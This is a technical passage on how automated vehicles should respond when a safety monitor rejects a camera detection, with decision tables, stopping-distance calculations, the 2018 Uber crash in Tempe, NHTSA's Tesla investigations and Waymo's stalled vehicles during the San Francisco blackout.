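When the cage rejects an object, the planner, which is the software that chooses the car's path and speed, still needs something to act on. It usually receives a list of objects, each with a position, a speed and a class such as "pedestrian", and a rejection does not fit into that list. Ferreira and colleagues found that in most monitoring studies the alert is only a flag, and researchers usually do not investigate what the system should do with it.

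Suppose the detector in the example brake labels a shape on the road "pedestrian" and the monitor rejects it. The engineers have four main options.

### Four ways to treat a rejected detection

The simplest rule is to delete the unrecognised detection from the list of objects sent to the planner. This assumes that most rejected detections are false, or that another system will handle the real ones. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), the published safety case for SMIRK, relies on both assumptions. It requires the pedestrian component to reject "false positive input that does not resemble the training data", and it assumes the car has other assistance functions, including one for large animals. Deletion fails when the detection is a real person whom the monitor does not recognise, such as someone carrying a mattress. The planner cannot detect this failure, because it receives the same list as it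 would on an empty road.

The cage can instead keep the position and size and change the label to "unknown". This assumes that something is there and that the detector has located it correctly. That is often reasonable, since a detector can draw an accurate box around a kangaroo while labelling it a pedestrian. But without a specific label, the planner cannot tell whether the object may step sideways like a pedestrian or will stay still like a bollard, so it needs a rule for how unknown objects move. This option also treats a drifting plastic bag as an obstacle.

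As a compromise, the system can report a broader class when it cannot determine the exact one. Ferreira and colleagues suggest reporting "vehicle" when an object could be a car or a truck, which preserves the information that the object probably follows a lane. This does not work when the object could be a pedestrian or a traffic cone, because the two share no such broader class.

The cage can also pass the detection on with wider uncertainty about the object's position. Suppose, with invented figures, that the planner keeps the car two standard deviations away from any object. If the cage raises the standard deviation from 0.25 metres to 1 metre, the margin grows from 0.5 to 2 metres. The margin around a person standing half a metre outside a 3.5-metre lane then covers 1.5 metres of the lane, which leaves just enough room for most cars. With a standard deviation of 1.5 metres, only 1 metre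 of the lane remains and the car has to stop. Whether the car can pass therefore depends on a standard deviation that the engineers may have little basis for choosing. Willers and colleagues point out that reliable confidence information would let a system give more weight to parallel sources of information, but a network's confidence is least reliable on unfamiliar input.

Finally, the cage can leave the decision to another sensor, such as lidar or radar. This assumes that the second sensor does not fail for the same reason as the camera, but heavy rain may cause both to fail. It also assumes that geometry is enough to make the decision. Lidar can help decide whether to avoid an unrecognised object, but it may not be enough to decide whether a pedestrian braking system should brake for it.

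### A decision table

In the main cases, the right option depends on whether the detector reports an object, whether the monitor accepts the input, and whether a second sensor detects an obstacle in the path. If the detector finds nothing, the monitor has to score the whole image, or the part where the second sensor detects something, to decide whether to accept the input.

The actions below are one reasonable way to fill the table and do not come from a standard. The emergency brake responds only to pedestrians, and the car's driver is watching the road.

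| Detector reports an object? | Monitor accepts? | Second sensor sees an obstacle? | Emergency brake with attentive driver | Driverless vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Brake | Brake or steer around the labelled object |
| Yes | Yes | No | Warn; brake if the detection persists | Treat the object as real and check again |
| Yes | No | Yes | Do not brake; warn | Assume an obstacle of unknown class |
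| Yes | No | No | Suppress the detection | Keep it with wide uncertainty and slow down |
| No | Yes | Yes | Do not brake; leave it to the driver and other functions | Assume an obstacle of unknown class |
| No | Yes | No | Do nothing | Drive on |
| No | No | Yes | Do not brake; warn | Assume an obstacle of unknown class and slow down, as the camera may be missing others |
| No | No | No | Do nothing; report the function unavailable if this persists | Slow down until the camera is reliable again |

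The emergency brake acts at once in only one of the eight cases. The driverless vehicle responds as if there is an obstacle whenever the second sensor detects one, whatever the camera and monitor report, and it drives on normally in only one case. The table offers no protection in that case. If the detector misses a low piece of cargo, the monitor does not flag the image as unusual, and the lidar beams pass above the cargo, the vehicle will drive into it.

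The second row is the most debatable for the emergency brake. Waiting for the detection to persist protects against ghost braking, but the vehicle travels farther before it brakes, and the second sensor may be the one that is wrong.

### Why the same rejection can mean opposite things

In the third row, the detector reports a pedestrian, the monitor rejects the image and the second sensor confirms that something solid is there. The emergency brake only issues a warning, while the driverless vehicle treats the object as an obstacle.

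The hazard ratings in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* explain the first choice. The paper rates a missed pedestrian as very high in severity but also high in controllability, because the driver can brake. It rates ghost braking as high in severity and very low in controllability, because the driver cannot counteract it. SMIRK must brake if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent, and the safety cage is there to meet the "only if" condition. Braking for an animal or a traffic cone on a collision course counts as ghost braking, even though the object is real.

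A small calculation shows how the driver reverses the decision. Suppose, with invented figures, that one in five rejected detections is a real pedestrian, that hitting a pedestrian has a cost of 100, and that needless emergency braking has a cost of 10. Braking for every rejected detection then costs 0.8 × 10 = 8 on average. If the driver avoids the collision in a share *d* of the cases where the brake stays off, not braking costs

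$$0.2 \times 100 \times (1-d).$$

If a driver would avoid 95% of these collisions, the expected loss from not braking is 1, so the car should not brake. Without a driver, the expected loss is 20, so the car should brake. A driverless vehicle can also slow down earlier and more gently, which further reduces the loss from being cautious.

The two choices are equally bad when *d* is 60%. Leaving the emergency brake off therefore depends on the driver paying attention. The example brake's C3 rating for a missed pedestrian was based on the opposite assumption. Relying on the driver is easier to justify for rejected detections in general than in the last second before a collision.

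### What a suppressing cage cannot recover

Many cages run only after the detector has found something. If *D* means that the detector reports a pedestrian and *A* means that the monitor accepts the input, the brake acts when

$$D \wedge A,$$

that is, when both are true. Every case in which this brake acts is also a case in which the detector alone would have acted. Adding the cage can remove false alarms, but it cannot recover a missed pedestrian, however good the monitor is.

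Suppose a detector finds 930 of 1,000 pedestrians and also makes 50 false detections. A cage that rejects 90% of the false detections and 2% of the correct ones reduces false detections to 5 but increases missed pedestrians from 70 to about 89. Engineers can tune the cage to bring the number of missed pedestrians back towards 70, but not below it.

Recovering missed pedestrians takes a second path to the brakes. If *O* means that an independent sensor reports an obstacle, the car can brake when

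$$(D \wedge A) \vee O,$$

meaning when either path calls for it. If the independent sensor catches 80% of the 89 missed pedestrians, about 18 remain. However, its false alarms do not pass through the cage, so they add to the five that the cage let through. SMIRK does not gain this benefit from its radar, because its camera model looks for pedestrians only where the radar has already detected an object. The radar is one more condition for braking, and a pedestrian it misses is lost as well.

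### Detecting obstacles without classifying them

A second path is most useful for unfamiliar objects if it does not need to know what they are. Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Perception Simplex*, argue that avoiding a collision does not require classification. If the obstacles occupy the regions *O*₁ to *O*_M, the car's position *x* has to stay outside all of them, which is the same as staying outside their union:

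$$x \notin O_1,\ \dots,\ x \notin O_M \iff x \notin \bigcup_{i=1}^{M} O_i$$

A map of occupied space therefore contains enough information, even if it does not distinguish a pedestrian from a fallen tree. They accept that labels help a car predict movement and plan manoeuvres. Without labels, their method checks whether the area the car could occupy will overlap with the area the obstacle could occupy within the time the car needs to stop. The size of the obstacle's area is hard to choose, because an area large enough for a running child would also have to surround every lamp post.

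In this design, the neural network does the normal driving, and a simpler lidar algorithm called Depth Clustering checks for obstacles the network missed. The algorithm separates out the points on the ground and groups the rest into objects. It processes a cloud of about 170,000 points in 40 milliseconds on a single processor core. When it finds a missed obstacle that could cause a collision, the system takes corrective action.

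Because the algorithm follows explicit geometric rules, Bansal and colleagues can derive what it is able to detect. They illustrate the idea with a simple condition on an obstacle of height *y* at distance *x*:

$$y \ge a x + b$$

The constants depend on the lidar. With invented values of *a* = 0.005 and *b* = 0.05 metres, the algorithm detects a 10-centimetre obstacle from 10 metres away and a 50-centimetre obstacle from 90 metres. If the car takes 0.35 seconds to respond and then brakes at 7 m/s², it can stop within 10 metres from about 35 km/h and within 90 metres from about 119 km/h. The car's maximum speed therefore depends on the smallest obstacle it must avoid. No comparable calculation exists for a neural detector, which may miss a large object at close range.

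Bansal and colleagues tested the detection algorithm on real sensor data and the complete system in simulation, where they deliberately made the network miss obstacles. The simulation shows that the second path works when needed, but it does not measure how often that path would brake needlessly on real roads. They motivate the work with four fatal crashes that have public investigation reports. In three, the automated system failed to detect a truck, a trailer or a crash barrier. The fourth is the crash in Tempe.

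An occupancy grid is another way to represent obstacles without labels. *Memory-Efficient Boundary Map for Large-Scale Occupancy Grid Mapping* (2026) describes the usual form, which divides space into small cubes called voxels and marks each one free, occupied or unknown. A planner must not treat "unknown" as "free", because a child may be standing in the unknown space behind a parked van.

A grid can also reveal movement. *Robust Dynamic Object Detection in Cluttered Indoor Scenes via Learned Spatiotemporal Cues* (2026) relies on the principle that anything that moves into free space must be a moving object. *SANDO* (2026), a planning system for robots, turns this into a procedure:

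1. Mark a voxel as static if it has been occupied for longer than a set time.
2. Mark a voxel as dynamic if it changes from free to occupied and has few static neighbours. The second condition prevents the edge of a wall from looking like a moving object.
3. Keep the dynamic label for a short time in case something briefly hides the object.
4. Group the dynamic voxels into obstacles and match each to the nearest one already being tracked.

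The procedure can follow a kangaroo without a kangaroo class. However, *SANDO* notes that it may underestimate an obstacle's size, because sensors usually capture only one face, and that it can confuse two obstacles whose paths cross.

Radar can also detect obstacles without classifying them. SMIRK calculates the time to collision by dividing an object's distance by its closing speed, which doesn't require knowing what the object is. For a car travelling at 50 km/h, a stationary person or traffic cone 55 metres ahead is about four seconds away.

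### The crash in Tempe

A system can detect an unknown object in good time and still hit it if the planner handles it badly. On 18 March 2018, a test vehicle running Uber's automated driving system struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the system had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact and tracked her until the collision, but never predicted her path correctly.

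Uber's system could label an object as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist or "other", meaning unknown. It predicted the object's path from a typical goal for its class and from its tracking history, the record of where it had been. For a vehicle in a traffic lane, for example, the goal was normally to continue along that lane.

Two rules undermined this. Whenever the label changed, the system ignored the tracking history and treated the object as new. The system also assigned no goal to an object labelled "other". According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, it treated such an object as static at its current location, and as a possible obstacle only if that location was directly in the car's path.

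| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Other (lidar) | Static |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Static |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left of the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between static and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Static |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Static, partly in the car's path |
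| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path |

The pedestrian was walking across the road the whole time, but the system predicted either that she was standing still or that she was travelling along the lane next to the car. Each time the system relabelled her, it discarded the evidence that she was moving sideways. At 1.5 seconds before impact, it planned to steer around her on the right, as if she would stay where she was. By 1.2 seconds, she had moved too far for that plan to work, and the system detected an emergency.

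It then held back from braking for one second. Uber called this "action suppression" and had added it because false alarms could cause violent manoeuvres. The pause gave the system time to verify the hazard and the human operator time to take over. When the pause ended, 0.2 seconds before impact, the system could no longer avoid the collision within its braking limits. Uber had designed the system not to brake hard merely to reduce the force of a collision, so it sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The car hit her at 63 km/h.

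The design also had no provision for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber's fleet had driven the route about 50,000 times, and operators told investigators that they occasionally encountered such pedestrians. In SOTIF terms, this was a known scenario missing from the specification.

### What a different rule would have changed

Uber's system reported an obstacle of unknown class several times before the crash, but assumed that it was static. Reporting an unknown obstacle was therefore not enough. The planner also needed the pedestrian's earlier positions, however the system had classified her.

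If the system had kept the pedestrian's earlier positions, it would have had 1.7 seconds of movement to work with by the time she entered the lane next to the car's, 3.9 seconds before impact. The car was then 74 metres away. Uber's limits allowed braking at up to 7 m/s², with deceleration rising by no more than 5 m/s² each second. From 72 km/h, the car would have covered about 26 metres while the braking built up and another 16 metres before it stopped, about 42 metres in total. It could therefore have started braking as late as a little over two seconds before impact and still stopped in time. Stopping this way would not have triggered action suppression, because it was within the normal limits.

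Uber made this change after the crash, so that the system keeps an object's earlier positions when its label changes. Uber also changed the system to allow for pedestrians crossing outside crosswalks. When Uber ran the sensor data from the crash through software from September 2018, the system began braking more than four seconds before the original time of impact. This result comes from Uber's own simulation and does not isolate the effect of the new tracking rule, because the software contained other changes and correctly labelled the woman a pedestrian from 88 metres away.

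A better rule for unknown objects would not help someone who steps out from behind a parked van 1.2 seconds before impact, when the braking rules matter more. In Tempe, the recorded speeds put the car about 22 metres from the woman 1.2 seconds before impact. Braking immediately within the old limits would have reduced the impact speed only to about 56 km/h. Uber later raised the limit on how quickly braking could increase from 5 to 20 m/s² per second and removed action suppression. With those changes, the same calculation gives an impact speed of about 37 km/h.

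The Volvo's factory-fitted emergency brake might have acted independently of Uber's system, but Uber had disabled it during automated driving because the two sets of radars could interfere with each other and the brake module could not prioritise between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement. Its system avoided the collision in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to below 16 km/h in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked ideally.

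A new tracking rule also would not have made the operator pay attention. Uber's emergency design relied on her to intervene, but she was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down for about five of the last six seconds before the crash. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. The system withheld braking as if it had the attentive driver in the table's fourth column, but it was effectively driving unsupervised.

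A more cautious rule can also bring back the false alarms that led Uber to suppress braking. Uber reported no increase in hard braking for false hazards after it removed action suppression, but it was then testing at no more than 40 km/h on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh. The result is therefore weak evidence of what would happen at 72 km/h, the speed at which Uber had tested in Tempe.

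## Choosing how the vehicle responds to a rejected input

Engineers who design a safety cage can choose from several responses between ignoring a rejected input and making an emergency stop. During the one-second pause before the Tempe crash, Uber's car neither braked nor alerted its operator. It could have slowed gently while the software checked the hazard.

The choice depends partly on the level of automation. At level 2, the system steers and controls speed while the driver supervises. At level 3, the driver may look away but must take over on request. A level 4 vehicle needs no driver inside its ODD. The times below are rough estimates.

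| Response | Time it needs | Level it suits | Hazard it creates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on with more margin | 1 to 2 seconds to move sideways, longer to open a gap | 2 to 4 | The car moves closer to other traffic |
| Slow down | About 3 seconds to lose 30 km/h | 1 to 4 | The car behind may run into it |
| Warn the driver | A second or more for the driver to look and act | 0 to 2 | Drivers learn to ignore frequent false warnings |
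| Hand over to the driver | About 10 seconds | 3 | The driver takes control before understanding the scene |
| Ask a remote operator | Seconds to minutes | 4 | The vehicle blocks the road while it waits |
| Stop in lane | 5 to 10 seconds from 108 km/h | 3 and 4 | Rear-end collisions, then a blocked lane |
| Pull over | Half a minute or more | 4, and some level 3 systems | The vehicle crosses lanes with doubtful perception |

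### More margin and less speed

Adding margin has few drawbacks, but a car can't always do it quickly. At 90 km/h (25 m/s), increasing the gap to the vehicle ahead from two seconds to three means dropping back 25 metres. A car travelling 2 m/s slower than the one in front needs 12.5 seconds to do that. A longer gap is therefore useful when conditions worsen slowly, while a sideways move suits an object that perception has located but can't classify.

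For an unknown object in the car's path, the important question is whether the car can stop in time. If the system confirms the object at distance *d*, the brakes act after a delay *t*, and the car then slows at a constant rate *a*, it needs

$$v\,t + \frac{v^2}{2a} \le d, \qquad \text{so} \qquad v_{\max} = -a\,t + \sqrt{a^2t^2 + 2ad}.$$

With *d* = 50 metres, *t* = 0.5 seconds and *a* = 6 m/s², the highest speed is −3 + √609 = 21.7 m/s, or about 78 km/h. The table repeats the calculation for other distances and for weaker braking, as on a slippery road:

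| Object confirmed at | Braking at 6 m/s² | Braking at 3 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| 30 m | 58 km/h | 43 km/h |
| 50 m | 78 km/h | 57 km/h |
| 100 m | 114 km/h | 83 km/h |

Driving somewhat faster than the limit greatly increases the impact speed. A car at 100 km/h covers 14 of the 50 metres before its brakes act, and it hits the object at about 66 km/h. The available distance is measured from the point of confirmation, so every frame the cage spends voting leaves the car less room to stop.

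Slowing down moves some of the risk to the car behind. If its driver reacts after a time τ and then brakes in the same way, the gap between the two cars shrinks by the change in speed multiplied by τ. With a reaction time of 1.5 seconds, a slowdown of 32 km/h shortens the gap by about 13 metres, while a full stop from 108 km/h shortens it by 45 metres. A driver following one second behind at 108 km/h has a gap of 30 metres, which is enough for the slowdown but not for the stop.

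### Unexpected braking in production cars

A large US investigation of moderate false slowdowns on real roads found no crashes. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the road safety regulator, examined reports that Teslas slowed suddenly for no visible reason while cruise control or a more advanced driver-assistance feature was on. It opened the case in February 2022 and closed it in June 2026. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) covers 695,000 Model 3 and Model Y cars and counts about 25,900 incidents, most of them from Tesla's own records.

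Drivers typically reported losing 10 to 20 mph (16 to 32 km/h) within one to three seconds at highway speed. The midpoints of these ranges give a deceleration of a little over 3 m/s², about half the braking in the 50-metre example. Many incidents happened in sunshine with shadows on the road. The cars stayed in their lanes and did not stop completely, and drivers usually pressed the accelerator to override the braking.

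NHTSA also found that some of the behaviour in Tesla's data matched the company's mid-2021 move from radar and cameras to cameras alone. Tesla released software updates in February and March 2022 to address the problem. Reports later fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026. However, complaint numbers also depend on publicity, and NHTSA noted that the complaints had coincided with a recall and news coverage.

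NHTSA closed the case because the demonstrated hazard was low, but stated that it had not ruled out a defect. The outcome is reasonably good evidence that a short, partial slowdown is a tolerable response when the monitor is wrong. It applies less well to driverless vehicles, which have nobody to press the accelerator, and it does not cover automatic emergency braking, which NHTSA treated as a separate system.

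### Warning the driver and handing over

A warning is quick to issue, but it helps only if the driver can act on it. At level 2 the driver is already responsible and should be watching the road. The UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) treats driver control assistance as level 2, and the UN rules for it require that the support not harm the driver's control over the vehicle. A warning about an unrecognised object can therefore be short, as long as it comes early enough and is usually right.

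Handover at level 3 takes longer. Suppose the driver gets ten seconds to look up, understand the scene and take the controls. At 30 m/s (108 km/h), the car travels 300 metres in that time. If the driver then has to stop, braking at 6 m/s² takes another 75 metres, so the system would have to detect the problem 375 metres ahead. At that speed, an object confirmed at 50 metres is 1.7 seconds away.

Automatic braking at 6 m/s² would stop the same car in five seconds, half the time allowed for the handover. The car therefore has to respond on its own to a sudden object, and can hand over afterwards if it still needs a driver.

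The main international rules for level 3 motorway driving are in UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 157*, which covers automated lane keeping systems. Britain's Vehicle Certification Agency, in *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles*, says such a system is in primary control and performs the driving task instead of the driver. According to UNECE, when the system asks the driver to take over (a transition demand), it must also suspend any on-board display the driver is using for something else. This doesn't affect a phone in the driver's hand.

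According to *UN R157* (2022), an entry on GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulations, amendments adopted in 2022 raised the top speed from 60 to 130 km/h. They also added provisions on lane changes and on minimal risk manoeuvres, which bring the vehicle to a safe state. During a ten-second handover, a car travels 167 metres at 60 km/h and 361 metres at 130 km/h. A system approved for the higher speed therefore needs much earlier notice of trouble, or has to manage more of it without the driver.

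Handover works best when the system can predict when it will reach its limit. If a map shows that the suitable stretch of motorway ends in two kilometres, a car at 108 km/h has more than a minute to return control to the driver. A monitor for unfamiliar input seldom gives that much warning, because it can only score what the sensors have already picked up.

### Asking a remote operator

A driverless taxi can request help from an operator in a control room. The answer may take only seconds, but the vehicle often has to stop and wait for it, so this response suits a confusing junction at low speed but not an object on a motorway. It also requires a working data connection and a free operator. Both were under strain in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, when a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of the city.

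Waymo designed its vehicles to treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop. In some cases, a vehicle also sends a request for a person to confirm that it can proceed. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company introduced these checks as a precaution during its early deployment. A confirmation request works much like a rejection by a safety cage because the vehicle has an interpretation of the scene but does not act on it without confirmation.

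The vehicles crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The trouble came from the requests, as a filing by Waymo (2026) to California's utilities commission describes:

- **12:00 pm.** The first traffic signals went dark. For several hours, the vehicles had no notable problems with them.
- **About 5:00 pm.** Requests rose far above their usual volume, and answers slowed down. Some vehicles stood waiting at intersections.
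- **About 5:55 pm.** Waymo suspended its ride service and hurried to park its vehicles or bring them back to their depots.

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo vehicles spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that met the commission's definition of needing outside help. In more than 96% of these, the vehicle drove on by itself, and people had to retrieve it in the rest. Waymo says that not all the stops happened at dark signals, and that it cannot be certain in every case that the remote help was necessary. The figures don't show how many of the requests were false rejections.

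KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) and the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) both describe more than 1,500 stalled vehicles. That figure appears to count stops rather than vehicles, since only 829 vehicles were in the area. SFCTA reports that at least three vehicles obstructed emergency crews. An ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes, and fire crews could not get through to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the blackout. According to KQED, a city emergency dispatcher waited 53 minutes on Waymo's hotline for first responders.

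### Why the requests piled up

KQED reports that Waymo employed 70 remote operators for about 3,000 vehicles across the country. That can be enough when vehicles need help at different times. For example, if each vehicle drove for 75 minutes between requests and each answer took one minute (both invented figures), the fleet would send about 40 requests a minute, and 70 operators working at once could answer 70.

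Now suppose a power cut makes 800 of the vehicles send a request after every ten minutes of driving. Those 800 send 80 requests a minute, the others send about 29, and the queue grows by almost 40 a minute. It stops growing only because vehicles that are standing still do not send new requests. If *T* is the time in minutes that a vehicle spends waiting and getting its answer, the queue settles when

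$$\frac{800}{10+T} + \frac{2200}{75+T} = 70,$$

which gives a *T* of a little over eight minutes. Nearly 600 vehicles are then at a standstill at any moment, including more than 200 outside the blackout, if all of them share one queue. If the 800 vehicles instead drove for 30 minutes between requests, the total would be about 56 a minute and no lasting queue would form.

Waymo's changes after the blackout address this part of the problem. According to Waymo, staff now get an alert when requests about dark signals suddenly increase, and the company can mark a region as blacked out, which gives vehicles there more context so they send fewer requests. The second change in effect loosens the cage for one known condition. It does not help with an unlisted event that affects hundreds of vehicles at once.

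Outside experts focused more on operations than on the driving software. Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University told Fortune (2025) that the incident looked like an "operational management failure" and that Waymo should have suspended service as soon as its vehicles began having problems. In Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), Missy Cummings of George Mason University calls for federal rules that guarantee backup remote operations in a catastrophic failure. However, more operators would not help vehicles that lost their connection, and Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the outage also knocked out cellular networks.

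Waiting at a junction would probably count as a minor nuisance in a hazard analysis of a single vehicle. The rating changes when hundreds of vehicles wait at the same time, so engineers who choose this response also have to analyse the whole fleet. They need to limit how long a vehicle may wait and specify a second response for when it reaches that limit.

### Stopping in lane and pulling over

When a vehicle can't continue safely and nobody can take over, it has to reach a minimal risk condition, a stable state in which it is usually stopped. The simplest way is to brake in its own lane. This requires little perception, because the vehicle only has to follow the lane until it stops. From 108 km/h, gentle braking at 3 m/s² takes ten seconds and 150 metres.

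The stopped vehicle then becomes an obstacle. If 1,000 vehicles an hour use a motorway lane and the car stands there for 20 minutes, about 330 drivers have to notice it and go around. Pulling over removes most of that danger, but the vehicle has to find a shoulder or a parking space and may have to cross other lanes first. If the nearest suitable place is 400 metres away, reaching it at 54 km/h takes about 27 seconds.

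Which responses are safe depends on what the cage rejected. If the monitor rejected one object in the front camera's view, the side cameras and lidar may still be reliable enough for a lane change. If mud or spray has degraded all the sensors, stopping in lane may be the only manoeuvre left. An engineer can rank the stopping places, such as a parking space, then the shoulder, then the current lane, and set a minimum perception quality for each.

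San Francisco showed that a vehicle may also be unable to reach the better place. That evening, Waymo's chief executive wrote to the mayor that all vehicles had pulled over or were heading back to base, and that "given congestion pull over may be best at times", according to Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026). In an analysis, Stanford's Center for Internet and Society pointed out that some of the vehicles were blocking one another. Clearing them could mean moving particular vehicles first, which is hard for a system that treats each vehicle as independent.

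California has since introduced a rule that fines robotaxi companies if their vehicles stop and block first responders for more than 30 minutes, as Moon (2026) reports in *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders*. A state law had also given operators until 1 July 2026 to staff a phone line on which first responders can reach a person within 30 seconds.

### A single object or a lasting change

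The monitor may give a high score to both a kangaroo on the road and fog, but the kangaroo is a problem for a few seconds, while fog can last for hours. It makes no sense to brake for each rejected frame in fog, or to hand over control because of a kangaroo. The system has to distinguish the two cases, most simply by counting how many frames it rejects over a longer period.

If the monitor processes ten frames a second and falsely rejects 1% of them, it falsely rejects about six of the 600 frames it handles in a minute. A strange object in view for four seconds adds at most 40 rejections, which keeps the rejection rate for that minute under 8%. Fog could push the rate above 50%. A rule that switches to degraded operation when the cage rejects 20% of the frames in a minute would be triggered by the fog but not by the object. The car still needs a faster rule for the object, and it should slow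 down in the fog before the minute is over.

In degraded operation, the vehicle continues at a lower speed and keeps more distance. By the stopping calculation, if fog reduces the range at which the system can confirm an object to 50 metres, the car should drive no faster than 78 km/h, or 57 km/h if the road is also slippery. Driving that slowly may be dangerous on a motorway where others are driving at 110 km/h, and the system should then leave automated mode. A handover is practical here because no object requires a decision within two seconds, although the driver takes over in conditions that are difficult for people too.

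The vehicle's response should also depend on why the input was rejected. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* gives the example of a traffic sign detector built for Europe. A Chinese sign is outside the detector's operational design domain (ODD), while a rare European sign that appeared in only a few training images is inside the ODD but poorly covered by the model. The rare sign calls for caution at one junction, whereas a series of Chinese signs suggests that the car is somewhere it should not be driving itself.

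A lasting change can be hard to detect. Tesla gave its cars software to detect when conditions degrade the cameras and to warn the driver, and NHTSA has been investigating whether it works. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) covers about 2.4 million cars with Full Self-Driving, which relies on cameras alone and requires supervision. NHTSA identified nine crashes, one of them fatal, in conditions such as glare, fog and airborne dust.

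In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the system did not detect the poor visibility, or did not alert the driver until immediately before the impact. In a number of them, it also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla began developing an update in June 2024, and its own analysis suggests that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. NHTSA moved the case to a more detailed engineering analysis in March 2026 and has not yet reached a conclusion. If the crashes happened as described, both the monitor and the response failed, because the drivers could have slowed down for glare or dust if the system had warned them earlier.

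Roadworks are a lasting change unrelated to weather. Cones, shifted lanes and workers can continue for kilometres, and the layout may be unfamiliar even if each object is familiar. In November 2026, the California Department of Motor Vehicles in effect narrowed the ODD of Waymo's vehicles by banning them from the state's freeways as an "imminent hazard" (Kelety, 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*). Waymo linked the stoppage to recent encounters with construction zones on Highway 101, according to KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026).

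### Scaling the response to the risk

So far each response has followed from a yes-or-no rejection. A cage can also use the score itself, responding more strongly the stranger the input is. The car can then begin a mild response sooner, before the system has confirmed anything.

Suppose a car at 90 km/h will confirm or dismiss an object when it is 50 metres away. If the car keeps its speed until then, it can't stop in time, because the highest speed from which it can stop within 50 metres is 78 km/h. If it brakes gently, at 2 m/s², from 100 metres away, it reaches the 50-metre point at 74 km/h and can still stop. If the object turns out to be a shadow, the car has lost 16 km/h in 2.2 seconds, about the mildest slowdown that Tesla drivers complained of.

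The cut-offs for the two steps can differ widely. Suppose the loss is 100 for hitting the object, 10 for needless emergency braking and 0.5 for a needless gentle slowdown. If the car can avoid the collision only by slowing down early, gentle braking is worthwhile when the probability of a real obstacle is above 0.5%. Hard braking at 50 metres is worthwhile only above about 9%. A single cut-off would therefore cause either too many emergency stops or too few early slowdowns.

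Another approach is to choose the action that leaves the most time before a hazard materialises. *Systematic Modeling Approach for Environmental Perception Limitations in Automated Driving* (2023) describes a framework by Edward Schwalb in which the vehicle does this while continuously monitoring for imminent hazards. For a car at 90 km/h with an obstacle 50 metres ahead, maintaining speed leaves two seconds before impact. Braking immediately at 6 m/s² leaves 3.3 seconds and reduces the impact speed to 18 km/h.

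However, ranking actions by time alone can favour a more dangerous one. If the car could also steer into the path of an oncoming vehicle 3.6 seconds away, that option would rank above braking, even though the collision would be far worse. A rule like this must also weight severity or restrict which actions the vehicle may consider.

Engineers can also link the perception system's uncertainty to speed. They could measure how far away the system reliably confirms objects at each level of disagreement among the networks in an ensemble, and put that distance into the stopping formula. If the range falls from 100 metres at low disagreement to 30 metres at high disagreement, the speed limit falls from 114 to 58 km/h. The car would slow down in rain or at dusk without a separate rule for either. But the method depends on the quality of the uncertainty measure. If all the networks confidently mistake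 an unfamiliar object for empty road, the car will keep driving at 114 km/h.

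## Testing whether the cage works

Engineers test a safety cage by measuring its mistakes on recorded data and then checking whether the vehicle is safer with the cage than without it. Good results on recorded data don't guarantee a safer vehicle, because a false alarm that is harmless on an empty road may cause a crash in dense traffic.

### The test procedure

A sensible procedure starts with the cheapest tests:

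1. **Familiar data.** Before training, the engineers set aside part of the familiar data. They use some of it to choose the threshold and the rest to measure false rejections. *EvoEye* (2026), a study of monitors for Baidu's open-source driving system Apollo, collected 12 hours of data for each type of scenario and held out six. A quarter of the held-out data served to set thresholds, at false-alarm rates of 1% and 5%, and the rest was for testing.
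2. **Unfamiliar data.** If the engineers use unfamiliar examples to choose or tune the monitor, they need different kinds for the final test. They might tune on animals and test on fallen cargo.
3. **Graded difficulty.** The unfamiliar data should range from slightly to very different from the training data, for instance from a person in a heavy coat to a person carrying a mattress to a kangaroo. Weather and sensor faults need several strengths.
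4. **Simulation of the whole system.** Ferreira and colleagues describe tests that play the same scenarios with and without the monitor. The testers count the dangerous outcomes the monitor prevented and the times it intervened needlessly.
5. **Road driving.** The engineers can first disconnect the cage from the brakes and record what it would have done.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* adds that independent testers should verify the model on a dataset that its developers could not access during training.

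Road driving measures false rejections well because nearly all the input is ordinary, but it is a slow way to measure missed anomalies. In the invented risk budget for the example brake, a car meets an unfamiliar object once every 1,000 hours and the model mishandles one in five. Collecting 59 mishandled objects would take about 295,000 hours on average, or four months of non-stop driving by 100 cars.

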